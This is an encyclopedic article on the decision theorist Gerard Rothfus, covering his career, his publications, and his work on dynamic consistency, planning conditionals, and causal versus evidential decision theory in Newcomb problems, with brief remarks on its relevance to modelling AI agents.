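# Gerard Rothfus: Decision Theory, Planning and the Foundations of Preference in AI Alignment

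## Gerard Rothfus's career and field

Gerard Rothfus is a philosopher who works on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know the outcomes of its acts. He is an assistant professor of philosophy, politics and economics at Texas Christian University (TCU) in Fort Worth. In most of his papers, he asks whether an agent that follows a given theory of choice can also carry out its own plans. He usually works within the framework of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in *The Logic of Decision* treats acts, states of the world and outcomes all as propositions, which can be true or false.

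None of Rothfus's listed papers is about artificial intelligence. They are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because two other philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Aydin Mohseni, have argued for Jeffrey's framework as a model of artificial agents.

### From Irvine to Fort Worth

Rothfus earned degrees in mathematics and philosophy at Pepperdine University in April 2014, then went on to the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine. According to his curriculum vitae from his next post, he completed a master's degree in Mathematical Behavioral Science there in the summer of 2019 and a doctorate in philosophy a year later. Simon Huttegger chaired his dissertation committee, and the other members were Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett.

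The dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*, examines arguments about sequences of choices in Jeffrey's framework. For some forty years, decision theorists had used such arguments to defend the standard principles of rational choice, claiming that an agent's own later decisions will work against it if it breaks a principle. Nearly all of that work used frameworks in the style of the statistician Leonard Savage, which separate states, acts and consequences and treat each act as a function from states to consequences. Jeffrey's framework doesn't separate them. The thesis covers how to represent a plan in this framework and whether an agent who chooses acts for their causal effects can stick to one.

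Rothfus gave a talk on "Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice" three times in the first half of 2018, first at an Irvine conference in honor of Skyrms and later at Oxford. The journal article with that title came out in 2024. He also ran Irvine's reading group in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, from 2016 to 2019. He taught logic at Irvine and a course on rationality and decisions at California State University, Long Beach.

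In October 2020 Rothfus moved to the University of Konstanz in Germany as a postdoctoral researcher on Wolfgang Spohn's Koselleck Project, which dealt with the foundations of decision theory and game theory. He joined the philosophy, politics and economics program at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill on August 1, 2022, as a teaching assistant professor, according to *Gerard Rothfus*, a UNC staff page. Rothfus calls the same job a postdoc in *gerard joseph rothfus*, a short profile on a directory for philosophers, but the university's title is probably the one to use.

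By 2025 Rothfus was at TCU, in the John V. Roach Honors College. A TCU profile from that year describes two of his courses, Happiness and The Logic of Democracy. Both use formal models, many of them from decision theory and game theory, to explore broad philosophical questions. The Logic of Democracy covers Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

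The publication list on PhilPeople, the same philosophers' directory, is short and mostly of a piece:

| Year | Title | Journal | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Review of Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* | Philosophy of Science | Chad Marxen |
| 2020 | Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision | Philosophical Studies | – |
| 2021 | Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice | Synthese | Simon Huttegger |
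| 2022 | A plan-based causal decision theory | Analysis | – |
| 2024 | Evidence, causality, and sequential choice | Theory and Decision | – |
| 2025 | A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning | Philosophy and Phenomenological Research | – |
| Forthcoming | Deference and Decision | Theory and Decision | Daniel Herrmann |

The 2025 article, unlike the others, is about ethics. It concerns trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one other person's death. Many people accept turning the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, yet reject pushing a person into its path to stop it. One person dies either way, so a theory that counts only outcomes has trouble explaining the difference. The traditional doctrine of double effect explains it by causal structure. The death is the means of saving the five when the person is pushed,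 but a side effect when the trolley is turned. Rothfus represents such cases as structural causal models, which specify how each variable depends on others, and adds what a moral theory needs to tell the cases apart. His interest in causation, as opposed to mere correlation, carries over from his work on choice.

### The links to Mohseni and Herrmann

Aydin Mohseni was about a year behind Rothfus at Irvine. He earned the same master's degree in 2020 and a doctorate from the same department in 2021 (Mohseni 2022, *curriculum vitae*). Huttegger co-chaired his doctoral committee too, with Cailin O'Connor, and Skyrms again served on it. The two students overlapped at Irvine for roughly five years, and both helped with the 2020 Formal Epistemology Workshop, Rothfus on the program committee and Mohseni as a facilitator.

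Mohseni wrote on a different subject, the social epistemology of science, which studies how a research community's habits and incentives affect what it discovers. He had come to Irvine with a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon University, and after fellowships at the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Pennsylvania he returned to Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor. In an interview with the university, Mohseni explains that he now uses game theory and decision theory to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. He grants that today's leading models often have incoherent "beliefs" and "values" and do not resemble the agents in these theories. But he argues that if later systems become more rational, it will matter which theory of rational choice they adopt and which they ought to adopt.

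Herrmann is more directly connected to Rothfus, because the two have written a paper together. In his profile on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Daniel Herrmann*, he describes himself as a decision theorist, formal epistemologist and philosopher of AI, and an assistant professor at UNC Chapel Hill. He is also a former fellow of PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. He was previously affiliated with the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, according to its page *D.A. Herrmann, Dr*.

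Rothfus and Herrmann have both worked at UNC, but the published dates do not show that they overlapped there. Herrmann's profile does not name a doctoral university. Herrmann's strongest academic tie to the other two is Skyrms, who served on both of their committees and wrote "Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions" (2025) with Herrmann, an article PhilPeople lists under the *University of North Carolina, Chapel Hill Department of Philosophy*. Herrmann and Mohseni also had a joint draft on why the social sciences are hard by May 2022, well before the early 2025 posts on decision theory.

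### Desirability and the two rules of choice

Jeffrey's measure of value is desirability: how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true. If two propositions X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, with their probabilities as weights:

$$\text{des}(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,\text{des}(X) + P(Y)\,\text{des}(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

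Suppose you are waiting for a parcel. There is a probability of 0.2 that the book you want has come, which has a desirability of 10, a probability of 0.6 that a free sample has come, with a desirability of 2, and a probability of 0.2 that nothing has come. A neighbor tells you that there is a parcel at the door but not which one. The desirability of that news is (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 4. It is closer to 2 than to 10 because the sample is three times as likely as the book. The chance that nothing has come is left out of the calculation because the neighbor has ruled it out.

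An act is also a proposition ("I take the umbrella"), so it has its own desirability. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the most desirable act, the one whose truth would be the best news. The agent evaluates an act by weighting each possible state of the world by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The formula does not distinguish between an act that causes a state and one that is merely a sign of it.

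Causal decision theory puts that distinction at the center. Its rule is to choose the act expected to cause the best results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the probabilities of an act's outcomes depend on the act, and the causal theorist counts only causal dependence. If people take umbrellas mostly on wet days, my taking one is a sign of rain, but that is no reason to leave it at home. The two rules give the same advice in most everyday decisions, because an act is usually a sign of exactly the results it helps to produce.

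Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend different acts in a Newcomb problem, a choice in which an act is evidence about a state that it cannot affect. In the standard version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If desirability is measured in dollars, taking one box has a desirability of 990,000 and taking both has 11,000, so the evidential rule favors taking one box. The causal theorist replies that your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, whatever probability you give to the million being there.

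Both rules have awkward consequences in Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023) notes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that the evidential rule recommends a dominated act, meaning one that does worse than its rival in every possible state of the world. The causal rule tends to leave its followers poorer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this result even for a variant in which both boxes are transparent. In that variant, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz argues that taking both is still the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Rothfus sided with the causal rule on Newcomb problems in the dissertation.

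Some philosophers have tried to show that the conflict is not as deep as it looks. According to one older proposal, a self-aware agent will notice the inclination (the "tickle") on which the prediction is based. Once the agent knows about this inclination, the act gives no further evidence about what is in the boxes. Critics have argued that such attempts fail. Khan builds on a newer reconciliation by Huttegger, Rothfus's supervisor, which models deliberation as a process instead of a single calculation. Rothfus's dissertation also concludes that the two rules agree for fully rational agents, but it relies instead on a principle about how such agents see their own acts.

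"Deference and Decision", written with Herrmann, raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to improve on both the evidential and causal rules. It considers two principles. The first is that you should never assess what to do by using the value of events that your evidence rules out. The second is that if you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, you should do it now. The second principle favors taking both boxes, because someone who had looked inside the opaque box would take both, whatever was in it. Herrmann and Rothfus prove that no decision theory can satisfy both principles if it also agrees with the evidential and causal rules wherever those two agree. A new theory must therefore give up one of the principles or reject the two rules' advice in some cases where they agree.

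A plan covers several choices, and the standard Rothfus applies to plans is dynamic consistency, which requires that an agent's own attitudes never stop it from carrying out the plan it judged best at the start. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's shorter version, "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". Suppose a diner decides at home that it is best to go to a restaurant and skip dessert. If the diner sees the menu and now prefers the cake, they violate the standard, because their own change of preference stops the plan. If the kitchen closes early and there is no dinner, the plan fails, but the diner has not been inconsistent. Dynamic consistency also matters for computation, because analysts often solve a sequence of choices by working backward from the last one, settling what the agent would do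 there and treating that as fixed when they turn to the choice before it. This method is safe only if the choices it finds add up to the plan that looked best at the start. In Savage's framework, a plan is fairly clearly a more complicated act, with a consequence for each state. Jeffrey's theory gives desirabilities only to propositions, so anyone checking whether an agent who maximizes desirability is dynamically consistent must first say which proposition a plan is.

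## How to value a plan in Jeffrey's decision theory

The question of which proposition to identify with a plan matters only if rational agents must be dynamically consistent, and philosophers disagree about whether they must be. Rothfus defends this requirement in the opening chapter of his dissertation, as do Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*.

### The case for keeping to a plan

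Huttegger and Rothfus represent a sequence of choices as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent picks a branch, and at others nature does and the agent learns something about the world. A plan specifies one move for every choice the agent could face while following it. Their version of dynamic consistency requires that a plan the agent judges acceptable at any point, not just the start, remain acceptable at every later point the agent can reach by following it.

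One argument starts from what it means to plan. A company's plan to cut production if demand falls already accounts for that fall. Suppose a manager ranks this plan above its rival on Monday and below it on Tuesday, although the plans provided for everything that happened in between. It is doubtful that the manager was evaluating them as plans.

The other argument is that changing preferences can cost you money. Suppose you would rather save your bonus than spend it, but you expect to want to spend it by the time it arrives. You may well pay a fee to lock the money away, whereas someone with steady preferences would have saved it for free. Decision theorists call the general version of this a dynamic Dutch book, a set of bets spread over time that leaves the agent with a loss whatever happens.

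The strongest rival view is that a rational agent may foresee its later changes of mind and work around them. Brian Hedden's theory of "time-slice rationality" supports this view. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, takes it to imply that "you" at different times are not, in principle, a single decision-maker. If that is right, you should do what is best by your present attitudes and treat your later choices as facts to predict. For example, a diner who expects to give in and order cake can pick a restaurant that doesn't serve it. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. Steele, in *Dynamic Decision Theory*, describes it as the orthodox approach and contrasts it with resolute choice, in which the agent also gives weight to the past, including its earlier resolutions.

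Robert Strotz introduced a precise version of the sophisticated approach to economics in the 1950s, called "consistent planning". Economists usually interpret it as a game between one person's several selves. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) shows that conditions on a single individual's preferences over decision trees are enough to characterize it, so it would be unfair to treat the sophisticated approach as an excuse for weakness of will. However, the economist Peter Hammond argued in a 1976 article, whose abstract appears on the University of Warwick's page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, that even a sophisticated agent whose tastes change is likely to make choices that fit no preference relation.

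Foresight also doesn't always protect you from such a loss. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) discusses Patrick Maher's objection that the agent will foresee the Dutch book and so can avoid it, but in the bonus example you pay the fee precisely because you foresee the change. A time-slice theorist can accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality, since paying to restrain your later self would be like paying for a lock to keep out a thief.

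A reviewer raised a different objection to Huttegger and Rothfus. An agent might lose its preference for a plan halfway through, regain it before the next choice that matters, and still carry out the plan. They reply that the agent failed by the standards it held in the middle. If we cut off the start of the tree, the middle becomes the beginning, and the agent fails to carry out the plan it judged best there. This is a good answer to someone who cares only whether the original plan succeeds, but it is less effective against Hedden, who denies that an agent's attitudes at one time have to fit its attitudes at another. For readers who side with Hedden, Huttegger and Rothfus offer the weaker claim that an agent has practical reasons to arrange its attitudes so that it avoids such losses. Their technical results are of interest even if only the weaker claim is true.

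### Risk-sensitive and incomplete preferences

The requirement bears on a long debate about which departures from standard decision theory are rational. Rothfus argues in his dissertation, according to the abstract in his *Academic CV*, that some preferences about risk are open to an objection that does not apply to incomplete preferences, where the agent cannot rank two options at all.

A pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows the trouble with risk. In their two-stage form, you draw one of 100 tickets. Of these, 89 end the game immediately, each paying $1 million in the first version and nothing in the second. In both versions, the other 11 let you choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

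Many people would plan to take the certain million in the first version, because it guarantees that they leave rich. In the second version they would plan to gamble. They will probably win nothing anyway, and a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. The 89 tickets add the same amount to both plans within each version, so they cancel out, and the two preferences contradict each other (writing $u$ for utility and amounts in millions):

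$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\,u(1) < 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Once you have drawn one of the 11 tickets, both versions leave you with the same choice. If your preference depends only on what can still happen, it will be the same in both, and in one version you will want to abandon your plan.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that arguments from dynamic inconsistency have been prominent in debates about preferences that violate separability, such as the Allais preferences. Separability requires, roughly, that the value of what happens in one event not depend on what would have happened in another. A risk-sensitive person can escape the argument by choosing resolutely, which means gambling as planned because the risks already run still count. The Allais preferences are therefore dynamically inconsistent only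 on the assumption that the past no longer matters. Someone who finds these preferences reasonable may prefer to give up that assumption.

If your preferences are incomplete, however, they may not stop you from carrying out a bad plan. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, gives the example of a scuba diving holiday and a safari that you can't compare. Suppose you still can't compare them when a $50 fee is added to the scuba holiday. You can book the scuba holiday now, or wait and choose later between the safari and the scuba holiday with the fee. Waiting and then going diving is clearly a bad plan, because you could have had the same holiday for $50 less. But once you have waited, none of your preferences rules out going diving, because you can't rank diving with the fee against the safari.

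This agent may blunder, but its attitudes don't force it to. The acceptable plans at the start were to book the scuba holiday at once or to wait and take the safari, and it can carry out either. Huttegger and Rothfus use an abstract version of this case to explain why they chose a one-way definition of dynamic consistency. Under it, plans that start out acceptable must stay acceptable, but a plan that starts out unacceptable may become acceptable later. They think it is more important that a rational agent be able to avoid bad plans than that it be guaranteed to.

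An opponent could insist on the two-way definition, and the holiday-maker would then fail as well. But the two cases would still differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality does not require complete preferences, but most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, think it requires preferences that one could coherently extend. The holiday-maker could extend theirs by deciding that the safari is better than either scuba option. The person with the Allais preferences cannot do this, because they have already ranked the options and would have to change their mind about one of them.

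### Turning a plan into a proposition

To apply this to Jeffrey's theory, Huttegger and Rothfus have to build a proposition for each plan, which they do by working back from the ends of the tree. At an end point, the plan is the proposition that describes where the agent has arrived. At a choice, it is "I take this option, and then I carry out the rest". Where nature moves, it is a conjunction of conditionals, one for each thing the agent might learn, such as "if it rains, I will read, and if it is dry, I will have a picnic". Rothfus calls these planning conditionals because he wants a name that is neutral between the several ways to understand the "if".

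The simplest reading is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It needs only "and", "or" and "not", which Jeffrey's framework already has. On this reading, "if it rains, I will go for a walk" is true on every dry day and on wet days when I go for a walk.

This can lead a desirability maximizer to make a plan it will not keep. As an illustration, let E be the proposition that it rains, with a probability of 0.5. A dry day is worth 10. If it rains, I will either read at home (A), which is worth 2, or go for a wet walk (B), which is worth 0. I know my habits and give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 in the event of rain. Jeffrey's averaging rule then gives:

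$$\text{des}(\text{if } E, B) = \frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 9.09$$

$$\text{des}(\text{if } E, A) = \frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.45 \times 2}{0.5 + 0.45} \approx 6.21$$

So I plan to walk if it rains. Then it rains, I compare 0 with 2, and I stay in and read.

The walking plan scores well because it is good news about the weather, which has nothing to do with whether walking is a sensible response to rain. I hardly ever walk in the rain, so when the conditional "if it rains, I will walk" is true, that is most likely because the day is dry. Learning that the conditional is true would lower my probability of rain from 0.5 to about 0.09.

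The reversal disappears if the conditional is independent of E, meaning that its truth is no evidence about whether it will rain. Independence requires dividing up the dry days too. "If it rains, I will read" is true on nine-tenths of them and "if it rains, I will walk" is true on the other tenth, the same proportions as on wet days. The probability of a dry day is now 0.5 given either plan. The reading plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the walking plan 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

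| Plan | Chance of rain if the material conditional is true | Desirability, material reading | Desirability, independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, read | 0.47 | 6.21 | 6 |
| If it rains, walk | 0.09 | 9.09 | 5 |

This repair requires a richer set of propositions. Even on a dry day, there has to be a truth about what I do if it rains, and we can't construct it from facts about the weather and my acts using only "and", "or" and "not". Huttegger and Rothfus use the philosopher Richard Bradley's earlier extension of Jeffrey's framework, which includes such conditionals.

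The problem with the material conditional need not arise elsewhere in decision theory. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, defends it for statements of the form "if I take action a the outcome will be x". The "if" in these statements introduces the agent's own act rather than something the agent might learn, as it does in a planning conditional.

### What the papers prove

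Rothfus's "Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision" (2020) responds to Arif Ahmed, who accuses the causal rule of dynamic inconsistency and treats this as a reason to adopt the evidential rule instead. In a 2018 talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus used an example from Skyrms to argue that evidentialists do little better. According to the 2020 paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Jeffrey's theory is dynamically consistent in a restricted class of problems but not in general.

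One result from that paper is that an agent's own choices never change how it ranks the plans still open to it. Every plan that begins with a given option already includes taking that option, so taking it shifts the desirability of all those plans by the same amount. Only news from nature can reverse the ranking. The paper's negative result is that such reversals do occur if planning conditionals are material conditionals, as in the wet walk example.

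Huttegger and Rothfus argue that we should instead read planning conditionals as indicatives, which suppose that something is in fact true, rather than as subjunctives, which concern what would happen if it were true. In their example, someone with very low self-esteem is considering a job at a prestigious law firm. If the firm were to offer them the job, accepting would be a good idea. But if they learn that the firm has offered it, they will conclude that the firm can't be as prestigious as they thought, and turn the job down. The indicative seems to fit better because a plan guides what to do after learning something.

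Their main theorem says that an agent who maximizes desirability is dynamically consistent if its planning conditionals meet two conditions that Bradley sets for indicatives:

- **The Indicative Property:** the agent ranks "if E, A" at least as high as "if E, B" exactly when it ranks "E and A" at least as high as "E and B".
- **Additivity:** if exactly one of several events will happen, the desirability of a plan with one conditional for each event is the sum of the desirabilities of those conditionals.

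For the sum to make sense, each conditional has to count as a gain or loss relative to what the agent already expects. In the example, I expect 5.9 before I make any plan. On the independent reading, "if it rains, I will read" adds 0.1, and "if it rains, I will walk" subtracts 0.9.

The proof starts with a plan that is best before nature moves. Additivity implies that each of the plan's conditionals is the best one available for its event, since otherwise the agent could improve the plan by swapping in a better one. If one of these conditionals is "if E, then A", the Indicative Property implies that "E and A" is at least as good as "E and B" for any alternative B. Learning E subtracts the same amount, the desirability of E, from both, so the agent still ranks A at least as high as B when the time comes to act.

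The theorem assumes that the agent updates both its probabilities and its desirabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for incorporating new evidence. Huttegger and Rothfus add, without giving the proof, that neither of Bradley's conditions is enough by itself.

They also prove a partial converse. If an agent ranks "if E, A" at least as high as "if E, B" but prefers "E and B" to "E and A", there is some decision tree in which its ranking of two plans will reverse. This reversal violates what they call preference stability, which is stricter than dynamic consistency because it covers plans the agent was never going to choose. For example, an agent that prefers a first plan to a second and the second to a third should still prefer the second to the third after failing to carry out the first. The paper leaves open which conditions are both necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency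 itself.

How much the theorem vindicates Jeffrey's theory depends on the independent case for the two conditions. The Indicative Property already ties the ranking of conditionals to the ranking the agent will have once it learns E, so it accounts for much of the stability that the theorem establishes. Huttegger and Rothfus defend the property separately, on the grounds that to value an indicative is to suppose its first part true as a matter of fact. They also think causal decision theorists should care about the result. Many of them accept Jeffrey's account of desirability, even though they reject it as a guide to choice, and which of two plans is better news should not change over time for no reason.

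Little published work discusses the theorem. Bradley (2022), in a piece for the same journal collection, addresses a separate issue, answering Johanna Thoma's criticism of his view that preferences are a type of judgment. Work on how people update their beliefs in indicatives is more relevant. In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang discuss a roll of a fair die, where "low" means 1, 2 or 3. It is natural to give "if it landed low, it landed on 2" a probability of one third, and to become certain of it on learning that the number is even. These judgments seem to leave a person open to a Dutch book.

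They also conflict with conditionalization. Someone who learned that the number was odd would be certain that the conditional was false. Since even and odd are equally likely, the starting probability should have been one half. This may be a problem for Huttegger and Rothfus whenever nature moves more than once, because the rest of the plan still contains conditionals when the first piece of news arrives. In their proof, the agent updates its attitudes to those conditionals by conditionalization too.

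## Whether causal decision theory undermines an agent's own plans

Huttegger and Rothfus's theorem covers agents who maximize desirability. Causal decision theorists don't maximize it in a Newcomb problem. Arif Ahmed argues in his book against the causal rule, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), that the rule leads them to abandon their own plans. Some causalists deny that the rule is at fault. Rothfus agrees with Ahmed that this inconsistency is a serious defect, but he attributes it to the agent's beliefs about its own acts and keeps the causal rule.

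### Ahmed's charge

Ahmed's main example, Newcomb Insurance, is a Newcomb problem followed by a bet on whether the predictor was right. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing one box or both, but before looking inside the opaque box, you must take one of two bets. Bet C gains $25 if the prediction was correct and loses $75 if it was incorrect. Bet I loses $25 if the prediction was correct and gains $75 if it was incorrect. You have no idea what you will do, so you start with a credence of 0.5 in each prediction.

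In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz works through a variant of Ahmed's case with the same two bets. In his variant, the transparent box is empty, the predictor never errs, and you may also toss a coin to decide. In the version here, the transparent box contains $10, which gives a causalist a reason to prefer taking both boxes.

| Plan | Payoff if the predictor expected one box | Payoff if the predictor expected both | Causal value at the start | Value given your choice of boxes |
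|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, then C | 125 | −75 | 25 | 105 |
| One box, then I | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, then C | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Both boxes, then I | 185 | −15 | 85 | 5 |

Your choice of boxes can't affect the prediction, so at the start a causalist gives each prediction a weight of 0.5 under every plan. The bets alone are then worth:

$$C: 0.5 \times 25 - 0.5 \times 75 = -25 \qquad I: 0.5 \times 75 - 0.5 \times 25 = 25$$

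The best plan is to take both boxes and then bet I. So you take both boxes. But that is strong evidence that the predictor expected you to, and you are now 90% sure that the prediction was correct:

$$C: 0.9 \times 25 - 0.1 \times 75 = 15 \qquad I: 0.1 \times 75 - 0.9 \times 25 = -15$$

You switch to C. All that has happened in the meantime is that you carried out the first half of your own plan.

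The switch is embarrassing by the causalist's own standards. Whatever the predictor expected, you leave with $35, but you would have left with $75 by taking one box and betting I. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem rests on a principle that Schwarz calls "Could-Have-Done-Better", which says not to choose an act if you know that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. The causalist's two choices, taken together, violate this principle.

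An evidentialist doesn't have this problem here. The last column of the table gives the evidential value of each plan, which is highest for taking one box and then choosing C. After taking one box, the evidentialist is 90% sure that the prediction was correct and still prefers C.

In Ahmed's other example, Psycho Insurance, the causalist seems to accept a guaranteed loss. Pressing a button costs you $1 if the predictor expected you to press it and pays you $1 if not. Afterward you can bet that the prediction was accurate, which gains you 50 cents if you're right and loses you $1.50 if you're wrong. Since you trust the predictor, you expect to take the bet. Pressing and betting then loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Yet if you start out thinking that the predictor probably expected you to press, the causal rule favors pressing, because if you didn't press, you would probably lose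 $1.50 on the bet.

### The causalist reply

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that your initial credence will change as you deliberate. As you become convinced that not pressing is right, you also become convinced that the predictor expected this, so you expect to gain 50 cents by not pressing and then taking the bet. In the version of causal decision theory he prefers, you look for choices that still seem best once you are confident of making them, and pick the best of these. This version avoids the loss, but he grants that a more permissive one, which allows any such stable choice, might not.

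The same thought applies to Newcomb Insurance. Taking both boxes and making bet I looked best only while you were unsure whether you would take both. Once you settle on that plan, you should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, which makes bet I a bad one. The value of a plan can therefore depend on your not expecting to follow it, so Schwarz finds it implausible, from a causal point of view, that each part of a plan that starts out best must stay best as you carry it out.

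In Schwarz's own variant, the power to bind your future choices makes you worse off, because the predictor leaves worse options for people who have it. If you could choose a whole plan at once, the only stable one would be to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was incorrect, which yields $75 on average. If you make the two choices separately, you can settle on one box and then bet that the prediction was correct, which yields $125.

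This is a good reply to the original example, because anyone who can work out what they are about to do will find it hard to maintain the starting credence of 0.5. It is less convincing for a case described by a reader of Schwarz's post. You pick one of three boxes, A, B and C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has left empty the box it expects you to end up with, and has put $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. If $x$ is your credence that you will keep your first box, keeping it is worth $100x - 100$ and exchanging it is worth $100x - 60$. Exchanging is better by $40 whatever $x$ is, so a causalist always pays, even though they could have picked the second box for free at the start. Schwarz conceded that the case is "still worrying" and appears to break a weakened form of dynamic consistency.

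Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a similar loss. On Tuesday a seller will offer you two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has already put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whatever you believe about her prediction, you must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3, so by the causal rule you should buy one. On average you will lose 25 cents. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. A causalist who foresees buying on Tuesday will pay, although refusing both offers costs nothing.

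A causalist might say that it is right for an agent's perspective to change over time. Before the predictor studies you, committing to one box helps cause the million to be there, and afterward it doesn't, so it is reasonable to pay for the commitment early and take both boxes late. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defense for the ordinary Newcomb problem. They add that evidentialists need a similar one when both boxes are transparent, since they would pay to commit to one box before looking but take both after looking. The defense doesn't work for the seller's offer, because she made her prediction before Monday and nothing between Monday and Tuesday changes what you can influence. The causalist just values Tuesday's choice differently on Monday, while it is still in the future, than on Tuesday.

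### Rothfus's answer

Rothfus can't adopt Schwarz's reply, because he holds that rationality requires dynamic consistency. He also doesn't want to accept Ahmed's conclusion, because he thinks the causal rule is the better guide in Newcomb problems. He describes the result as a puzzle in which the correct account of a single choice leads to "diachronic tragedy", a bad outcome over time.

His solution is the principle of Autonomy: a rational agent takes what its acts indicate to coincide with what they cause. If an act $A$ can't affect a state $S$, Autonomy requires that

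$$P(S \mid A) = P(S)$$

In Newcomb Insurance, taking both boxes therefore leaves your credence about the prediction at 0.5. Bet I is still worth 25 and bet C is still worth −25, so you carry out your plan.

Building on Ahmed's work, Rothfus gives a method for turning a causalist's violations of Autonomy into dynamic inconsistency. The example already contains its main element, since taking both boxes raises your credence from 0.5 to 0.9 that the predictor expected this, without causing the prediction. Bet C breaks even at a credence of 0.75, so it looks bad when you plan (at 0.5) and good when you act (at 0.9).

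The same trick works more generally. Suppose an act would raise a causalist's credence in a state it can't affect from $p$ to $q$. Someone can offer to sell the causalist, after the act, a ticket that pays $1 if the state obtains, at a price between $p$ and $q$. The causalist plans to perform the act and refuse the ticket, but wants the ticket after performing the act. If the act isn't part of the best plan, paying the causalist to perform it can make it so. If the act would lower the credence instead, the ticket can pay when the state doesn't obtain.

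Rothfus also proves that Autonomy is sufficient for a causalist to be dynamically consistent. Under Autonomy, your own acts cause no reversals because performing the first part of a plan tells you nothing new about anything outside your control, so it gives you no new reason to change your mind about the rest.

The causal and evidential rules differ only in whether they weight an act's outcomes by what the act causes or by what it indicates. Autonomy makes these weights equal, so both rules assign the same value to any given act and lead to the same choice. In Newcomb Insurance, an evidentialist who satisfied Autonomy would also value taking both boxes followed by I at 85, and would choose that plan.

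Rothfus concludes that, for fully rational agents, following the causal rule amounts to maximizing desirability. The argument assumes that fully rational agents must be dynamically consistent. If that is right, and the recipe can lead any causalist who violates Autonomy into inconsistency, then fully rational causalists satisfy Autonomy. Someone who denies the requirement, as Schwarz does for some versions of it, can accept the theorem and still think that the two rules conflict.

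### Autonomy and the evidence about predictors

The obvious objection is that Autonomy requires you to ignore good evidence. Suppose you have watched the predictor play with thousands of people like you, and it correctly predicted the choices of 90% of those who took one box and 90% of those who took both. It seems unreasonable to believe that your own choice will be no evidence about what it predicted.

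You can satisfy Autonomy and still think that the predictor is usually right. Suppose you are 95% sure that you will take both boxes, 95% sure that the predictor expected this, and treat your choice and the prediction as independent. Then your probability that the prediction is correct is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. But you must also think that if you take one box, there is only a 5% chance that the predictor foresaw it. The predictor has a better record than that with people who took one box, so to satisfy Autonomy you would have to regard yourself as an exception.

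Ahmed had already considered the related view that people deliberating should treat their acts as independent of the past. The best argument he finds for it involves a gambling addict deciding whether to gamble. Her past lapses are evidence that she will gamble but not a reason to do so. If "what will I do?" and "what should I do?" are the same question while she deliberates, her history shouldn't affect her answer to either. Ahmed replies that "I will" can express a prediction or an intention, and only the intention should be insensitive to her history. Schwarz adds that the two questions clearly differ at the start of deliberation, and even at the end if she doubts her own rationality. Although he favors the causal rule, he agrees with Ahmed that the independence requirement is "implausible and unmotivated".

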